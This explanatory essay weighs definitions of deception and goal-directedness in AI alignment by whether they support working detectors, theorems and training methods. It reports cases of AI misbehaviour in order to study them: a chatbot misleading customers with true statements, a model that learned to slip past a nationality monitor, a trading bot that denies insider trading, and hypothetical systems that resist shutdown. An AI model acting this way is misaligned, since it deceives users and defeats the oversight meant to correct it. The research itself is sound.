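# Judging definitions in AI alignment by the detectors, theorems and training methods they support

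## What does it mean to judge a definition by its usefulness?

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend. Researchers want to know whether a system deceives its users, pursues goals, or engages in reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure of success without doing the job that the measure stands for. Much of this vocabulary comes from ordinary life, and each term has several rival definitions when applied to machines. One way to choose between them is to check how well each definition fits what people would say about particular cases. Another is to check whether it helps researchers build a detector that works, prove a theorem about the systems that matter, or train a system to behave differently. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave the classic account of judging concepts by their usefulness in 1950. He called it explication,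 the replacement of a vague concept with a more exact one that serves a stated purpose.

Suppose a shop sells used laptops through a chatbot. A customer asks whether the battery in a certain model is any good. The shop's tests show that it is bad. The chatbot replies that no customer has returned that model over its battery, which is true because the model went on sale yesterday. The customer concludes that the battery is sound and buys the laptop. When a model's battery did well in the tests, the chatbot quotes the results.

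Two definitions of deception give different answers about whether the chatbot deceived the customer. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports that Verma and colleagues define deception as a probabilistic divergence from factual truth that serves a goal. Read literally, that definition implies that the chatbot did not deceive her, because its one sentence was true. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adapts a definition from Ward and colleagues, under which an algorithm is deceptive if it causes someone to accept a false proposition as true and does not itself operate as though the proposition were true. By this definition, the chatbot did deceive her. She accepted the false proposition that the battery was sound, in the sense that she acted on it, and the chatbot did not operate as though the battery were sound, because in that case it would have quoted the test results.

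### Matching judgements about cases

The obvious way to settle the matter is to ask people. Most would probably say that the chatbot deceived the customer, which counts in favour of the belief-based definition. A definition passes the *fidelity test* if it classifies example cases as people do in their considered judgements or ordinary usage. To run the test fairly, a researcher chooses the cases and collects the judgements before working out what any definition implies. To pass, a definition must match more of the judgements than its rivals do.

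Philosophers have many such cases. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) recounts the criticism that the traditional definition of deception, "to cause to believe what is false", covers people who mislead by accident. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) lists jokes, metaphors, fiction, role play and plain error as ways to utter a falsehood without lying. A newer case, from *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), suits machines better. A system fills two blanks in a sentence with "will" or "will not" by flipping a fair coin for each. One time in four, the sentence says that the system will trade on insider information and will not admit this to the user. Nobody would call the coins deceitful, so a definition that considers only the printed words gets this case wrong.

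But people often have no firm judgement about machines, or have conflicting ones. Even where they agree, somebody can ask why a definition should match their judgement. Suppose a safety team adopted the definition that clears the laptop chatbot. If nothing would go wrong as a result, the mismatch is hard to care about. If the team's detector would miss chatbots like this one, that is an objection to the definition's usefulness rather than its fidelity.

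### Carnap's account of explication

Carnap set out his method for replacing inexact concepts in the first chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). Because the old concept, the explicandum, is inexact, the problem of replacing it can't be stated exactly either. Carnap therefore thinks it makes little sense to ask whether a proposed replacement is correct. He asks instead whether it is satisfactory, and whether it is more satisfactory than another.

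Carnap thought we should clarify what we mean by a word before replacing it with a more exact one. He complained that philosophers ask "What is causality?" or "What is justice?" and begin to answer before checking that the word is clear enough to work with. By his standard, a word is clear enough if a listener could predict how the speaker would apply it in most simple, ordinary cases. Examples and rough explanations are enough for this. For instance, someone might explain that by "salt" she means the stuff in the kitchen, not the chemist's wider class of salts, before she offers "sodium chloride" as the replacement.

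The replacement, or explicatum, has to meet four requirements:

1. Similarity. It can do duty in most of the cases where people have used the old concept, although considerable differences are allowable.
2. Exactness. Explicit rules govern its use and give it a place in a well-built system of scientific concepts.
3. Fruitfulness. It is useful for stating general truths: empirical laws if the concept is empirical, theorems if it is logical.
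4. Simplicity. It is as simple as the other three requirements permit.

Carnap's example is the word "fish", which before zoology meant roughly "animal that lives in water", so people who called whales and seals fish were not mistaken. Zoologists replaced this with a narrower concept, which Carnap calls *piscis*, meaning a cold-blooded vertebrate that breathes through gills. They could have defined an equally exact concept that stayed closer to ordinary usage and included whales and seals. They chose *piscis* because they could state many more general truths about cold-blooded vertebrates with gills, which share a great deal, than about animals that live in water, which have little else in common. Carnap adds that the zoologists changed a rule of language because of what they had discovered about animals, and did not discover that whales are not fish in the old sense.

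So fruitfulness can outweigh close similarity. Carnap did not drop similarity, though. When he explains that simplicity is secondary, he counts similarity, along with exactness and fruitfulness, among the more important requirements. It is easy to see why. The concept of a prime number is extremely fruitful, and it would be a hopeless definition of deception. Similarity ties the new concept to the job that the old one did, and how much of it a replacement needs depends on the job. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, points out that the everyday concept of fish is perfectly good for a fishmonger, and that the botanist's concept of a berry, which leaves out strawberries and includes aubergines, is no use in a kitchen. He also warns against assuming that fruitfulness beats every other virtue a concept might have, such as precision or explanatory power. (P.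 F. Strawson's objection, that explication merely changes the subject, is a separate worry.)

Carnap's own work on confirmation gives a better idea of what fruitfulness can amount to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* supplement on Carnap describes how he separated two exact concepts behind the word "confirms", as scientists use it when they say that evidence confirms a hypothesis. P(H) is the probability of a hypothesis H, and P(H | E) is its probability given the evidence E. On one concept, E confirms H if P(H | E) is above some fixed threshold, and on the other, if P(H | E) is greater than P(H). Evidence that raises a probability from 1% to 5% confirms the hypothesis in the second sense but falls far short of confirming it in the first. Carl Hempel had shown that several plausible assumptions about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other.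 Separating the two concepts removes the paradox, because some of the assumptions are about high probability and others are about increased probability. Neither concept is the correct one, but each is useful for something that the undivided word was not.

Fruitfulness needs a more precise definition than Carnap gave it. If a concept is fruitful because it figures in many general statements, measuring fruitfulness requires counting them, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* article notes that trivial variations can turn any one statement into endlessly many. This is less of a problem for alignment researchers than for philosophers of science, because alignment researchers usually want something more specific than many general laws.

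### Three tests of usefulness

The tests use a few terms from machine learning. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. When the model processes a text, it computes further numbers called *activations*. A *detector* is any procedure that takes a system's outputs or internal workings and returns a verdict, such as "deceptive" or "honest". A *probe* is a simple detector that uses activations as its input. It typically multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results, and flags the text if the total passes a threshold.

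To find good weights, researchers need examples with *labels*, which mark each example as deceptive or honest. The definition of deception determines which label an example gets. Under the grading instructions in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), for instance, the deceptive label does not apply to ordinary mistakes, to harmful advice that conceals nothing, or to a response whose reasoning considers a deceptive plan and then abandons it. A *held-out test* is an evaluation that researchers withhold from whoever designs or optimises the method, so that a good score cannot come from memorising the answers. In *reinforcement learning*, the system receives a number called the reward for its output, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely.

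A definition passes the *detector test* if researchers can use cases labelled by it to build a detector that also works on new kinds of case. For the laptop chatbot, the detector should work better than one trained on labels from the truth-based definition, on which a reply is deceptive only if it departs from the facts. Researchers would change only the labels, keeping the transcripts, model, type of probe, amount of training and held-out cases the same. If the training transcripts are about laptops, the held-out ones might be about loans or medicines.

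It is hard to score the two detectors fairly. If researchers mark each detector against its own definition's labels, a silly definition can win. For example, "any reply that contains the word battery" would yield a perfect detector. If they mark both against one definition's labels, they have chosen the winner in advance. They need an outcome that both sides accept as worth catching and that neither definition supplies. One such outcome could be customers saying, after seeing the shop's test results, that they would not have bought the laptop. Even that choice is open to dispute, and an outcome chosen carelessly can depend on one of the definitions being tested.

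A definition passes the *theorem test* if it supports a proved result about the systems of interest. This test requires no experiment. The assumptions and the desired conclusion stay fixed while the definition varies. As a toy example, suppose a chatbot earns a reward for every sale and pays a penalty for every false statement. Customers buy a laptop with a bad battery most often when they believe the battery is good, and some true sentence always produces this belief as reliably as a lie would. Reporting good test results, when they exist, sells laptops better than anything else. When the battery is bad, the best-rewarded behaviour is then to say the true but misleading sentence. It follows that the best-rewarded chatbot deceives its customers under the belief-based definition, but not under the truth-based one, because it never says anything untrue.

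To pass, a definition needs a valid proof whose assumptions hold, at least roughly, for chatbots that people build. The assumption that a true sentence is always available is a strong one. The definition must also do better than a rival that supports the same conclusion. If the rival needs weaker assumptions, it is more useful.

A definition passes the *intervention test* if a training method based on it changes the intended behaviour, including in situations where nobody measured that behaviour during training. Researchers would give identical copies of the chatbot the same amount of reinforcement learning on the same conversations. One copy would lose reward for false statements, and another for leaving the customer with a false belief that the chatbot does not itself act on. A third would get neither penalty, since training of any kind can shift behaviour. The belief-based definition passes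 if its copy misleads customers less often than both of the others, and does so for products that never came up in training. The truth-based penalty might eliminate false statements but lead the chatbot to mislead customers with true ones, leaving them no better off.

### Use and dependence

A definition can be used in successful work without contributing to its success. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from W. V. O. Quine. Mathematicians who build everything out of sets need a definition of the ordered pair (x, y), and their only condition is that if (x, y) = (z, w), then x = z and y = w. Kazimierz Kuratowski's definition, {{x}, {x, y}}, meets this condition, and so does {{y}, {x, y}}. Many theorems are proved in textbooks that start from Kuratowski's definition, but every theorem that needs only the condition would still hold under the other one. The success of those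 theorems is therefore no reason to prefer Kuratowski's version.

A successful detector, theorem or training method is a reason to choose one definition over another only if the success depended on that definition. To check this, researchers can replace the definition with a rival, keep everything else the same, and see whether the success disappears or shrinks. It isn't enough that the definition supplied the detector's labels, appeared in the theorem or fixed the training reward, because a rival might have worked just as well.

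Researchers can easily compare two definitions on data that barely distinguishes them. Suppose only 20 of 10,000 transcripts contain a true but misleading reply. The truth-based and belief-based definitions might then disagree only on those 20, so the two probes would probably be nearly identical, and an excellent score would support both definitions equally. To learn which is better, researchers have to add transcripts on which the definitions disagree.

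A definition can also contain clauses that add nothing to its usefulness. *AI Deception* (2025) requires that the false belief lead to an outcome in line with the system's objectives. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) requires both a deceptive intention and a deceptive behaviour. Researchers can test the clause about objectives, or the one about intention, by removing it, relabelling the examples and retraining the detector. If the detector does just as well, the clause didn't contribute to its performance. For a theorem, a reader can delete the clause and see whether the proof still goes through. Testing a clause's effect on a training result takes the most compute, since each rival definition needs its own training run.

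Whether a result depends on a definition is always relative to the alternatives that someone has tried. A detector might work better with the belief-based definition than with one based on plain falsehood, but work equally well with another definition that nobody has written down yet. Carnap would have accepted this, because he thought, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that the same vague concept can have several replacements, each for its own purpose.

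## Should a definition of goal-directedness start from its uses or from intuitions?

Many arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous assume that it will pursue goals. According to the best-known argument, a system with almost any goal has reason to stop people switching it off and to gather money and computing power, because these help it achieve that goal. Researchers call the property these arguments rely on *goal-directedness*, but they disagree about what it is. A chess program seems to have it and a falling rock doesn't, but a thermostat is a borderline case. Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, wrote several posts on how to define it. He started from people's intuitions and defended that choice, but later retracted the defence.

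### Five tests drawn from intuitions

Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman wrote a literature review, which LessWrong's *Goal-Directedness* page lists among the posts on the subject. (LessWrong is a forum where many alignment researchers publish.) They picked out five topics that kept recurring in what philosophers, neuroscientists and alignment researchers had written, and turned each into a test that could falsify a proposed definition:

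1. Goals. The possible goals can't include every utility function, that is, every way of assigning numbers to outcomes so that better ones get higher numbers. Rohin Shah had pointed out that any behaviour at all maximises some utility function, namely the one that gives 1 to exactly what the system does and 0 to everything else.
2. Explanation. The definition has to come with a way of explaining systems by their goals. The more goal-directed a system is, the better this explanation should predict it, compared with a mechanical one.
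3. Generalisation. More goal-directed systems adapt better when their surroundings change.
4. Far-sightedness. More goal-directed systems take account of consequences further in the future.
5. Competence. A system needs only a minimal ability to reach its goal, but the more goal-directed it is, the more efficiently it moves towards it.

The reviewers then applied the tests to four proposals. According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, a system has goals if treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires helps to predict it. This view did well on explanation, generalisation and competence, but it hardly specifies what a goal is and gives the long term no special place. The reviewers' main complaint was that nobody had made it precise. A second proposal does so by counting a system as goal-directed if the most efficient description of it is that it maximises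 a utility function. This deals with Shah's problem, because a utility function that just lists everything the system does is probably no simpler than a mechanical description.

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, had proposed six criteria: self-awareness, planning, choosing plans by their outcomes, sensitivity to large scales, coherence and flexibility. The reviewers found these satisfactory except in how they treat goals. Ngo describes goals as built from the system's own concepts, and nobody yet understands such concepts well enough to judge the idea.

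The remaining proposal, from Vanessa Kosoy, is fully formal. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there is a utility function U and a set of prior beliefs ζ such that every policy π′ that does at least as well by U and ζ satisfies

K(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) + K(U) + g

Here K is the length of the shortest program that produces something, and D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) measures how far ζ departs from a universal starting point ζ₀. Roughly, matching the policy takes a program at least g bits longer than a description of the goal. Kosoy showed that if two policies have the same goal, the one with more intelligence in this sense gets more expected utility, so the definition meets the competence criterion. It is doubtful that it meets the explanation criterion, because the inequality sets only a minimum for a policy's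 complexity, and it contains nothing about the long term.

The reviewers judged Kosoy's definition and the utility-based version of Dennett's view the most promising. Ngo's criteria had arguably done better on the tests than Kosoy's, which suggests that the tests didn't decide the matter. The reviewers marked Ngo's criteria down because they concern how goal-directedness emerges and give less help in predicting what a system will do, which is a complaint about usefulness. The far-sightedness test isn't purely a matter of intuition either. The reviewers found it almost exclusively in writing on alignment and suggested that it comes from arguments about AI risk, where distant consequences matter most.

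### The case against starting from uses

Shah commented on a draft that a definition reached in this way might not tell anyone much about AI risk, which was why he wanted one. Daniel Kokotajlo suggested looking for a definition under which the standard arguments about AI risk make sense. If none existed, he wrote, that would be great news, because the arguments would be wrong. Shimi called this the backward approach and argued against it in another post.

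Shimi had tried working backwards from Stephen Omohundro's arguments about *convergent subgoals*, the intermediate aims, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, that serve almost any final goal. Omohundro argues, for instance, that a system with goals will improve itself. Shimi looked for the feature of goal-directedness that this argument depends on, and found only that a goal-directed system does things that clearly make it better at reaching its goal. Omohundro's argument that such systems will become more rational depended on the same feature. But people already had this in mind when they spoke of goal-directedness. Shimi concluded that working backwards from the arguments only leads researchers back to the intuitions, so they might as well start there and check the finished definition against the risk arguments at the end.

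One commenter replied that the two approaches are hardly distinct. In the commenter's view, researchers who consult only their intuitions about human goals will miss important ideas, and those who also consult their intuitions about superintelligent machines are already thinking about the cases that the risk arguments concern. The commenter also saw no reason to expect a fundamental property behind the word, any more than behind "table" or "democracy", and recommended treating goal-directedness as a cluster of traits and working out which are most useful to include. Shimi answered that his intuitions were about a core concept, close to human goal-directedness, which researchers could later fit to alignment. He still thought it more efficient to find the core first, but he gave up the distinction between forward and backward, which he admitted had "felt shakier by the day".

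His original argument also reaches its conclusion too quickly. He found that one family of arguments relies on a vague idea, but those arguments can still limit how the idea is made precise. If an argument claims that all goal-directed systems do a certain thing, it fails under any definition that includes systems that don't do it.

### What four uses require

In *Applications for Deconfusing Goal-Directedness*, Shimi wrote "I was wrong" and credited John Wentworth with pushing him to start from applications. He explained that he had rejected working backward from applications because another approach felt more natural, and so had missed how much the uses of the concept restrict its definition. He worked through four of these uses.

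Shimi wants a definition under which high goal-directedness is necessary for having convergent subgoals. A system with low goal-directedness must then never have these subgoals, though a highly goal-directed system may also lack them. Researchers could look for such a definition by comparing systems with and without each subgoal, or by finding what policies need for the existing theorems on power-seeking to apply.

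Another use of a definition is to replace the optimal policies that theorists often let stand in for an AI with a goal. Nobody builds optimal systems for hard tasks, and even AlphaGo isn't strictly optimal at Go. If a danger arises only at optimality, studying it probably wastes time. If it also arises in merely competent systems, but researchers can recognise it only in optimal ones, they won't be ready when it appears. A definition should therefore include the competent systems that people build, and probably the average chess player, who is trying to win. It should also exclude some policies, or the category is useless. Shimi gives neither a necessary nor a sufficient condition here.

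Using the definition in *inner alignment* does require a sufficient condition. Inner alignment is the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the goal its designers trained it for. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, introduced the idea of a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective, possibly the wrong one. Shimi expects some dangerous systems to have goals without doing such a search. He wants a definition under which every goal-directed system, mesa-optimisers included, has the problems Hubinger and colleagues describe.

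The last use concerns *approval-directed* systems, which choose whatever action their overseer would approve of most. Shah and another researcher had suggested that these are less goal-directed than systems that simply maximise something. Shimi requires a definition to agree, though he admits that he shares this intuition but can't argue for it convincingly. For this use he returns to the fidelity test, since the constraint is a verdict on a type of case rather than a necessary or sufficient condition for anything.

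The constraints are much stronger in combination. Calling every system goal-directed would satisfy the one about convergent subgoals, and calling no system goal-directed would satisfy the one about inner alignment. Together, they imply that any system that can have convergent subgoals also has inner alignment problems. This is false for a planner whose goal was written by hand, which may well try to acquire resources but raises no concerns about which goal training has produced. Asking people whether thermostats have goals would not have revealed this problem. To fix it, Shimi needs either to limit the definition to trained systems or to use two definitions.

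Shimi's post lists promising lines of research but gives no definition that meets the constraints. Having a worked-out definition to test would make it easier to judge whether to start from uses or from intuitions.

### A formal measure

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's view into a numerical measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). MEG is how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a given utility function U than by assuming that it acts at random.

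To calculate it, start with every level of expected utility that some policy could reach, from the worst to the best. For each level, take the policy that reaches it while otherwise being as random as possible. The resulting set, M, contains predictions for agents that pursue U with every degree of skill. The score of a policy π comes from the member of M that predicts it best:

MEG(π) = max over m in M of E[ Σ ( log m(D | Pa) − log(1/n) ) ]

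The sum runs over the system's decisions D, Pa is whatever the system can respond to when it makes a decision, n is the number of options, and E is the average over how π behaves.

Suppose a mouse sits in the middle of a corridor with cheese at the left or right end, each equally likely. U is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't, and the mouse goes the right way 80% of the time. The best prediction in M also puts 80% on the cheese, so its average log-probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. A 50/50 prediction gets ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum with two options. One that always goes left scores 0, even though it is perfectly predictable, because assuming it wants cheese doesn't help predict where it goes. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores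 0.69, but MacDermott and colleagues mention that adding a minus sign for systems that do worse than chance would correct this.

Shimi wanted to replace optimal policies, and MEG fits that aim because a system can score well without being perfect. If nobody knows the goal, researchers can take the highest score over a whole class of utility functions. Those functions must not take the system's own actions as inputs, or every deterministic policy will get the top score, which is Shah's problem again. MacDermott and colleagues also proved that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through certain nearer events, it scores at least as high for goals about those events as for goals about the outcome. Someone worried about a system's long-term goals can therefore look for evidence that it is pursuing goals about the nearer events.

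The experiments used a small grid with a cliff along one edge. A good policy's score fell towards zero as its actions became more random. An optimal policy's score also fell as the task became easier, from 37.8 with one goal square to 18.9 with four, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying.

### Strange cases and practical failures

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. Some of their objections to MEG are that it gives unintuitive results, and others are that researchers can't compute it where it matters.

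Rajcic and Søgaard first remove the cheese from the mouse example. Every strategy is then equally good, so a mouse that wanders at random looks the same as one that seeks cheese, and they conclude that the definition is too permissive. But MEG gives the mouse a score of 0. All policies have the same expected utility, so the only member of M is the purely random policy, which predicts the mouse's behaviour no better than random guessing. Rajcic and Søgaard concede this in a footnote, but respond that 0 is also the highest score available, so every behaviour is equally goal-directed towards the cheese. That would matter if MEG were a fraction of the highest available score, but it isn't. They also imagine a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, and think the verdict depends on how one models the situation. But as long as both directions lead to the same utility, MEG is again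 0.

Their point about granularity is harder to answer. The mouse might want cheese, this piece of cheese, or an end to its hunger, and all three goals predict the same movements in the corridor. There may be no answer to which description best captures what the mouse wants, but for someone with a use in mind, the difference matters only where the candidate goals lead to different behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a mouse that is only aware of looking for something yellow, which is harmless until it meets a yellow thing that isn't cheese. MEG can't detect this problem, because it measures only how well a goal predicts behaviour in the situations the system actually encounters. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge the limitation, and add that two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if an early move takes them to different parts of the environment. The granularity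 objection therefore exposes a practical weakness in MEG, since a safety team wants to know what a system will do in new situations.

The objections about computation are directly about use. Rajcic and Søgaard put two mice in the grid, and each chooses a direction while observing the other's choice. A diagram of what influences what then contains a loop, but MEG is defined only for diagrams without loops. Methods from game theory can handle such cases, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Part of the trouble comes from the example, since nobody can react to a choice made at the same instant. If each mouse responds to the other's previous move, the loop disappears, and researchers could treat one mouse as part of the other's environment. This still leaves out how the mice adapt to each other's strategies, as AI systems may do when they work with people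 or other systems.

MacDermott and colleagues say that even with a single agent, the calculation may be intractable in large environments and requires running many different policies. Xu and Rivera, in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, had also found the most rigorous definitions difficult to compute in real-world settings.

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a system's MEG will be misleadingly low if the system is strongly directed towards something that nobody thought to measure. This is the most damaging limitation for Shimi's purposes, because Shimi wanted low goal-directedness to rule out convergent subgoals, and a low MEG doesn't rule them out.

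Rajcic and Søgaard's general conclusion, that a score reflects the fit between a system and someone's model of it, is less of a threat. *The Veto Variable* (2026) briefly answers worries of this kind by arguing that a formal measure makes the interpretation explicit and relative to stated candidate goals. Rajcic and Søgaard are themselves open to treating the measures as practical tools if researchers state their modelling assumptions up front and stick to suitable settings, which anyone who chooses definitions by their usefulness can accept.

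### Later measures and their uses

Tom Everitt, one of MEG's inventors, has since worked on a measure with a different purpose. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, complain that earlier approaches, MEG included, fail to separate goal-directedness from ability. They ask how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

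R is the average reward that the model earns on a task, R₀ is what random actions would earn, and R* is the most that a system with the same abilities could earn. Suppose that the mouse's nose points the right way only 80% of the time and the mouse always follows it. Its average reward is 0.6, which is also the best it can do, so its GD is 1. With a perfect nose and the same behaviour, it could have earned 1, and its GD would be 0.6. The original calculation of MEG gives 0.19 in both cases. (Listing the smell instead of the cheese's position as what the mouse responds to would raise the first mouse's MEG to 0.69, so a modeller can allow for a bad nose, but has to know about it.)

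Everitt and colleagues tested eight language models on building towers from blocks. They measured each skill separately, estimated how well a model could do if it used all of them, and compared that with its actual performance. Most models fell short, often because they measured the blocks too few times, and prompts urging them to try harder helped only somewhat. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are out of date, but the method can be used on newer models. The definition gives no score to odd cases such as a stone that craves cheese, though Rajcic and Søgaard suggest it might. A stone can do no better than chance, so its goal-directedness is zero divided by zero. Someone judging the definition by intuition would count this against it, but testing whether a chatbot is using its full abilities doesn't require a score for stones.

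A more serious gap in GD is that it requires a known task, so it can't reveal a goal that nobody gave the model. MEG at least allows a search over possible goals. A team looking for hidden goals therefore has reason to prefer MEG, while a company that wants more diligent assistants has reason to prefer GD, whichever better matches what people mean by "goal-directedness".

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, take up the critics' doubts about relying on behaviour alone. They had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate to a goal square in a grid. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. This is an example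 of the granularity problem in a real system, because behaviour alone doesn't settle whether the model had acquired a preference for keys or was merely distracted.

Arghal and colleagues therefore also trained probes on the model's activations, and recovered a rough map of the grid that included the positions of the model and the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard had earlier tried a similar idea on up to 1,000 small networks, each trained on one of two tasks, but their probes did no better than chance at identifying which task a network had learned. Those probes were trained on the networks' fixed weights, while Arghal and colleagues used activations during the task. Researchers can use the newer result to compare a model's moves with its apparent map of the grid, but a model can represent where the goal square is without having it as a goal.

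Some definitions draw on established usage but are meant for a specific job. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test of intentionality that Chiappetta and Mahari derived from American case law and philosophical writing about intent. A system that merely reacts gets 0 for purpose, one that can restate its goal but is easily redirected gets 1, and one that keeps its goal within a single context gets 2. The levels are meant as thresholds for managing risk. To be good thresholds, the higher levels would have to pick out systems that need closer control, and agreement with the courts can't show that they do.

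Shimi's requirement about convergent subgoals could be tested in much the same way. Researchers would score a wide range of systems, then check whether any low-scoring ones try to preserve themselves or gather resources. Examples like mice in corridors and towers of blocks give researchers little chance to check this. If a low-scoring system disabled its off switch to finish a task, that would count against the measure, even if the scores had seemed sensible.

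## What does a working detector show about a definition of deception?

A deception detector scores well when its outputs match labels, and those labels come from a definition of deception. Using the score to defend the definition is therefore circular.

Suppose the laptop shop keeps 1,000 chatbot transcripts. Under definition A, 100 of them are deceptive. Under definition B, 140 are, including 80 of A's 100. A detector flags exactly A's 100. Under A, it has perfect precision (everything it flags is deceptive) and perfect recall (it flags everything that is deceptive). Under B, its precision is 80%, because 80 of its 100 flags are right, and its recall is 57%, because it finds only 80 of the 140 deceptive transcripts. A detector that flagged exactly B's 140 would be perfect under B, but would have 57% precision and 80% recall under A. The scores alone give no reason to prefer either definition.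 Accuracy would hide the disagreement, because 840 transcripts are honest under both definitions, so A's detector is right about 92% of the transcripts even under B.

The choice between A and B depends on the 20 transcripts that only A labels deceptive and the 60 that only B does. If A is the truth-based definition and B the belief-based one, the reply about the laptop battery is among the 60, and the 20 might be false sales claims that no customer believed. Neither set of labels shows which of these matter to the shop, so the shop has to find that out another way.

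*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a transcript in which a chatbot works for a church with a rodent infestation. A visitor asks whether the staff know of any rodents. The chatbot says they do, but makes up the reassuring detail that the rodents stay well away from the sanctuary. MASK, a benchmark of how often models lie, labels the reply honest because it doesn't contradict the one fact MASK checks, that the staff know. A language model that was given the whole transcript judged the reply deceptive. When the two labels differed in this way, Smith and colleagues often agreed with the language model. But if they used its judgments as the correct labels, it would be a perfect detector by definition.

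The probes in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) responded to whether a model was working under an instruction to deceive, even when its answer happened to be correct. The probes may be working as intended if deception is defined as an attempt to mislead, but many of their flags are false alarms if it is defined as successfully misleading a person.

### Why trustworthy labels are scarce

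Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind want to detect *strategic deception*, which they define as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone in order to achieve something. They think the main obstacle is a shortage of examples that anyone can confidently label.

Some apparent deception is automatic. A stick insect fools birds without doing anything, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog that whines at the door when it just wants to play may have worked out what its owner will think, or it may have learned that whining gets the door open. One test is whether it gives up when the owner is obviously sceptical, as a bluffing poker player would.

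Smith and colleagues want similar evidence about models. They discuss a model that summarised loan applications for another copy of itself, which made the decisions. Training rewarded a bias towards certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically. It may have planned to get past the monitor, or it may have picked up a habit of harsh wording. Smith and colleagues would guess that it was a habit, but they say further investigation is needed to tell. If a researcher labels the summaries deceptive when they are only habitual, a perfect detector of strategic deception will be scored as wrong for not flagging them.

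A model may also be playing a role. In one common test, it plays a trading bot that gets an inside tip, and its manager later asks whether it traded on inside information. A model that falsely denies it may be deceiving the manager, or it may be writing dialogue for a crooked trader, for a user it doesn't expect to fool. In another scenario, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a Secret Service agent and assured the president that some documents were safe, adding stage directions about its posture and steady voice. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was likely to write prompts like these, it very often named AI safety researchers or machine-learning engineers.

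Prompts can also change what a model believes. Researchers usually establish a model's belief by asking it a question neutrally, and then label a contradictory answer given elsewhere as deceptive. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to stop claiming this. But when they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, it returned to its real identity as soon as they said it could stop roleplaying. They conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen had probably changed its belief about itself, in which case its claim was a mistake rather than a lie.

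Smith and colleagues attribute beliefs by taking Dennett's intentional stance. If we know what an animal wants and see what it does, we can often infer what it believes. But we are unsure about both the goals and the beliefs of a language model. If it is a chatbot that only talks, we also have no actions to compare with its words.

### Easier definitions and other workarounds

Researchers can try to get around these problems by changing the definition and detecting *lying*, which means saying something the model itself believes to be false, whatever its goal. Lies are easier to produce in the laboratory than strategic deception. Smith and colleagues consider this approach promising, but point out that it has versions of all the problems above, since lying also depends on what the model believes.

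The change also has a drawback, because the laptop chatbot didn't lie by this definition. Smith and colleagues suggest asking follow-up questions and checking the answers for lies. That might work here, because a chatbot asked directly whether the battery is sound has to either admit the truth or lie. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), by a team at the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a more general version, in which researchers would ask the model whether it had answered as a fully informed user would expect, supply "yes" as its reply, and see if a lie detector went off. The team says it's an open question whether detectors work on replies that the model didn't produce itself.

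Researchers who switch from detecting deception to detecting lies are choosing a definition for its usefulness, since they can label lies more reliably. They don't always acknowledge the switch. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) points out that some developers call their probes deception probes though they effectively train them as lie detectors.

Another workaround is to take labels from a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering. If a model writes that it intends to deceive someone, that is strong evidence of deception. But a model that deceives without writing down its intention would be labeled honest, so nobody could use these labels to distinguish a detector of deception from a detector of written plans to deceive.

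Researchers can also deliberately train a deceptive model. Models trained to show an unwanted behaviour are called *model organisms*. Smith and colleagues were initially optimistic about them, but concluded that training directly shapes what a model does and not what it believes, so researchers still have to check its beliefs as they would for any other model. Models that carry out real tasks provide better evidence, because their actions can contradict their words, but there are also more innocent explanations for what they do.

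The remaining option is to train a detector on simple cases and hope that it generalises. Smith and colleagues accept that it might, but they object that nobody could show that it had without trustworthy cases of strategic deception.

### From intentions to mechanisms

Even with perfect labels, a probe might fail for reasons unrelated to the definition's merits. In an earlier post, *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, Angelou and Smith (2025) argue that researchers first need to understand how descriptions of a system's intentions relate to descriptions of its mechanisms. Calling a system deceptive is a claim about what it believes and wants, whereas interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of neural networks, describes circuits and patterns of activation. It isn't obvious how to get from one description to the other.

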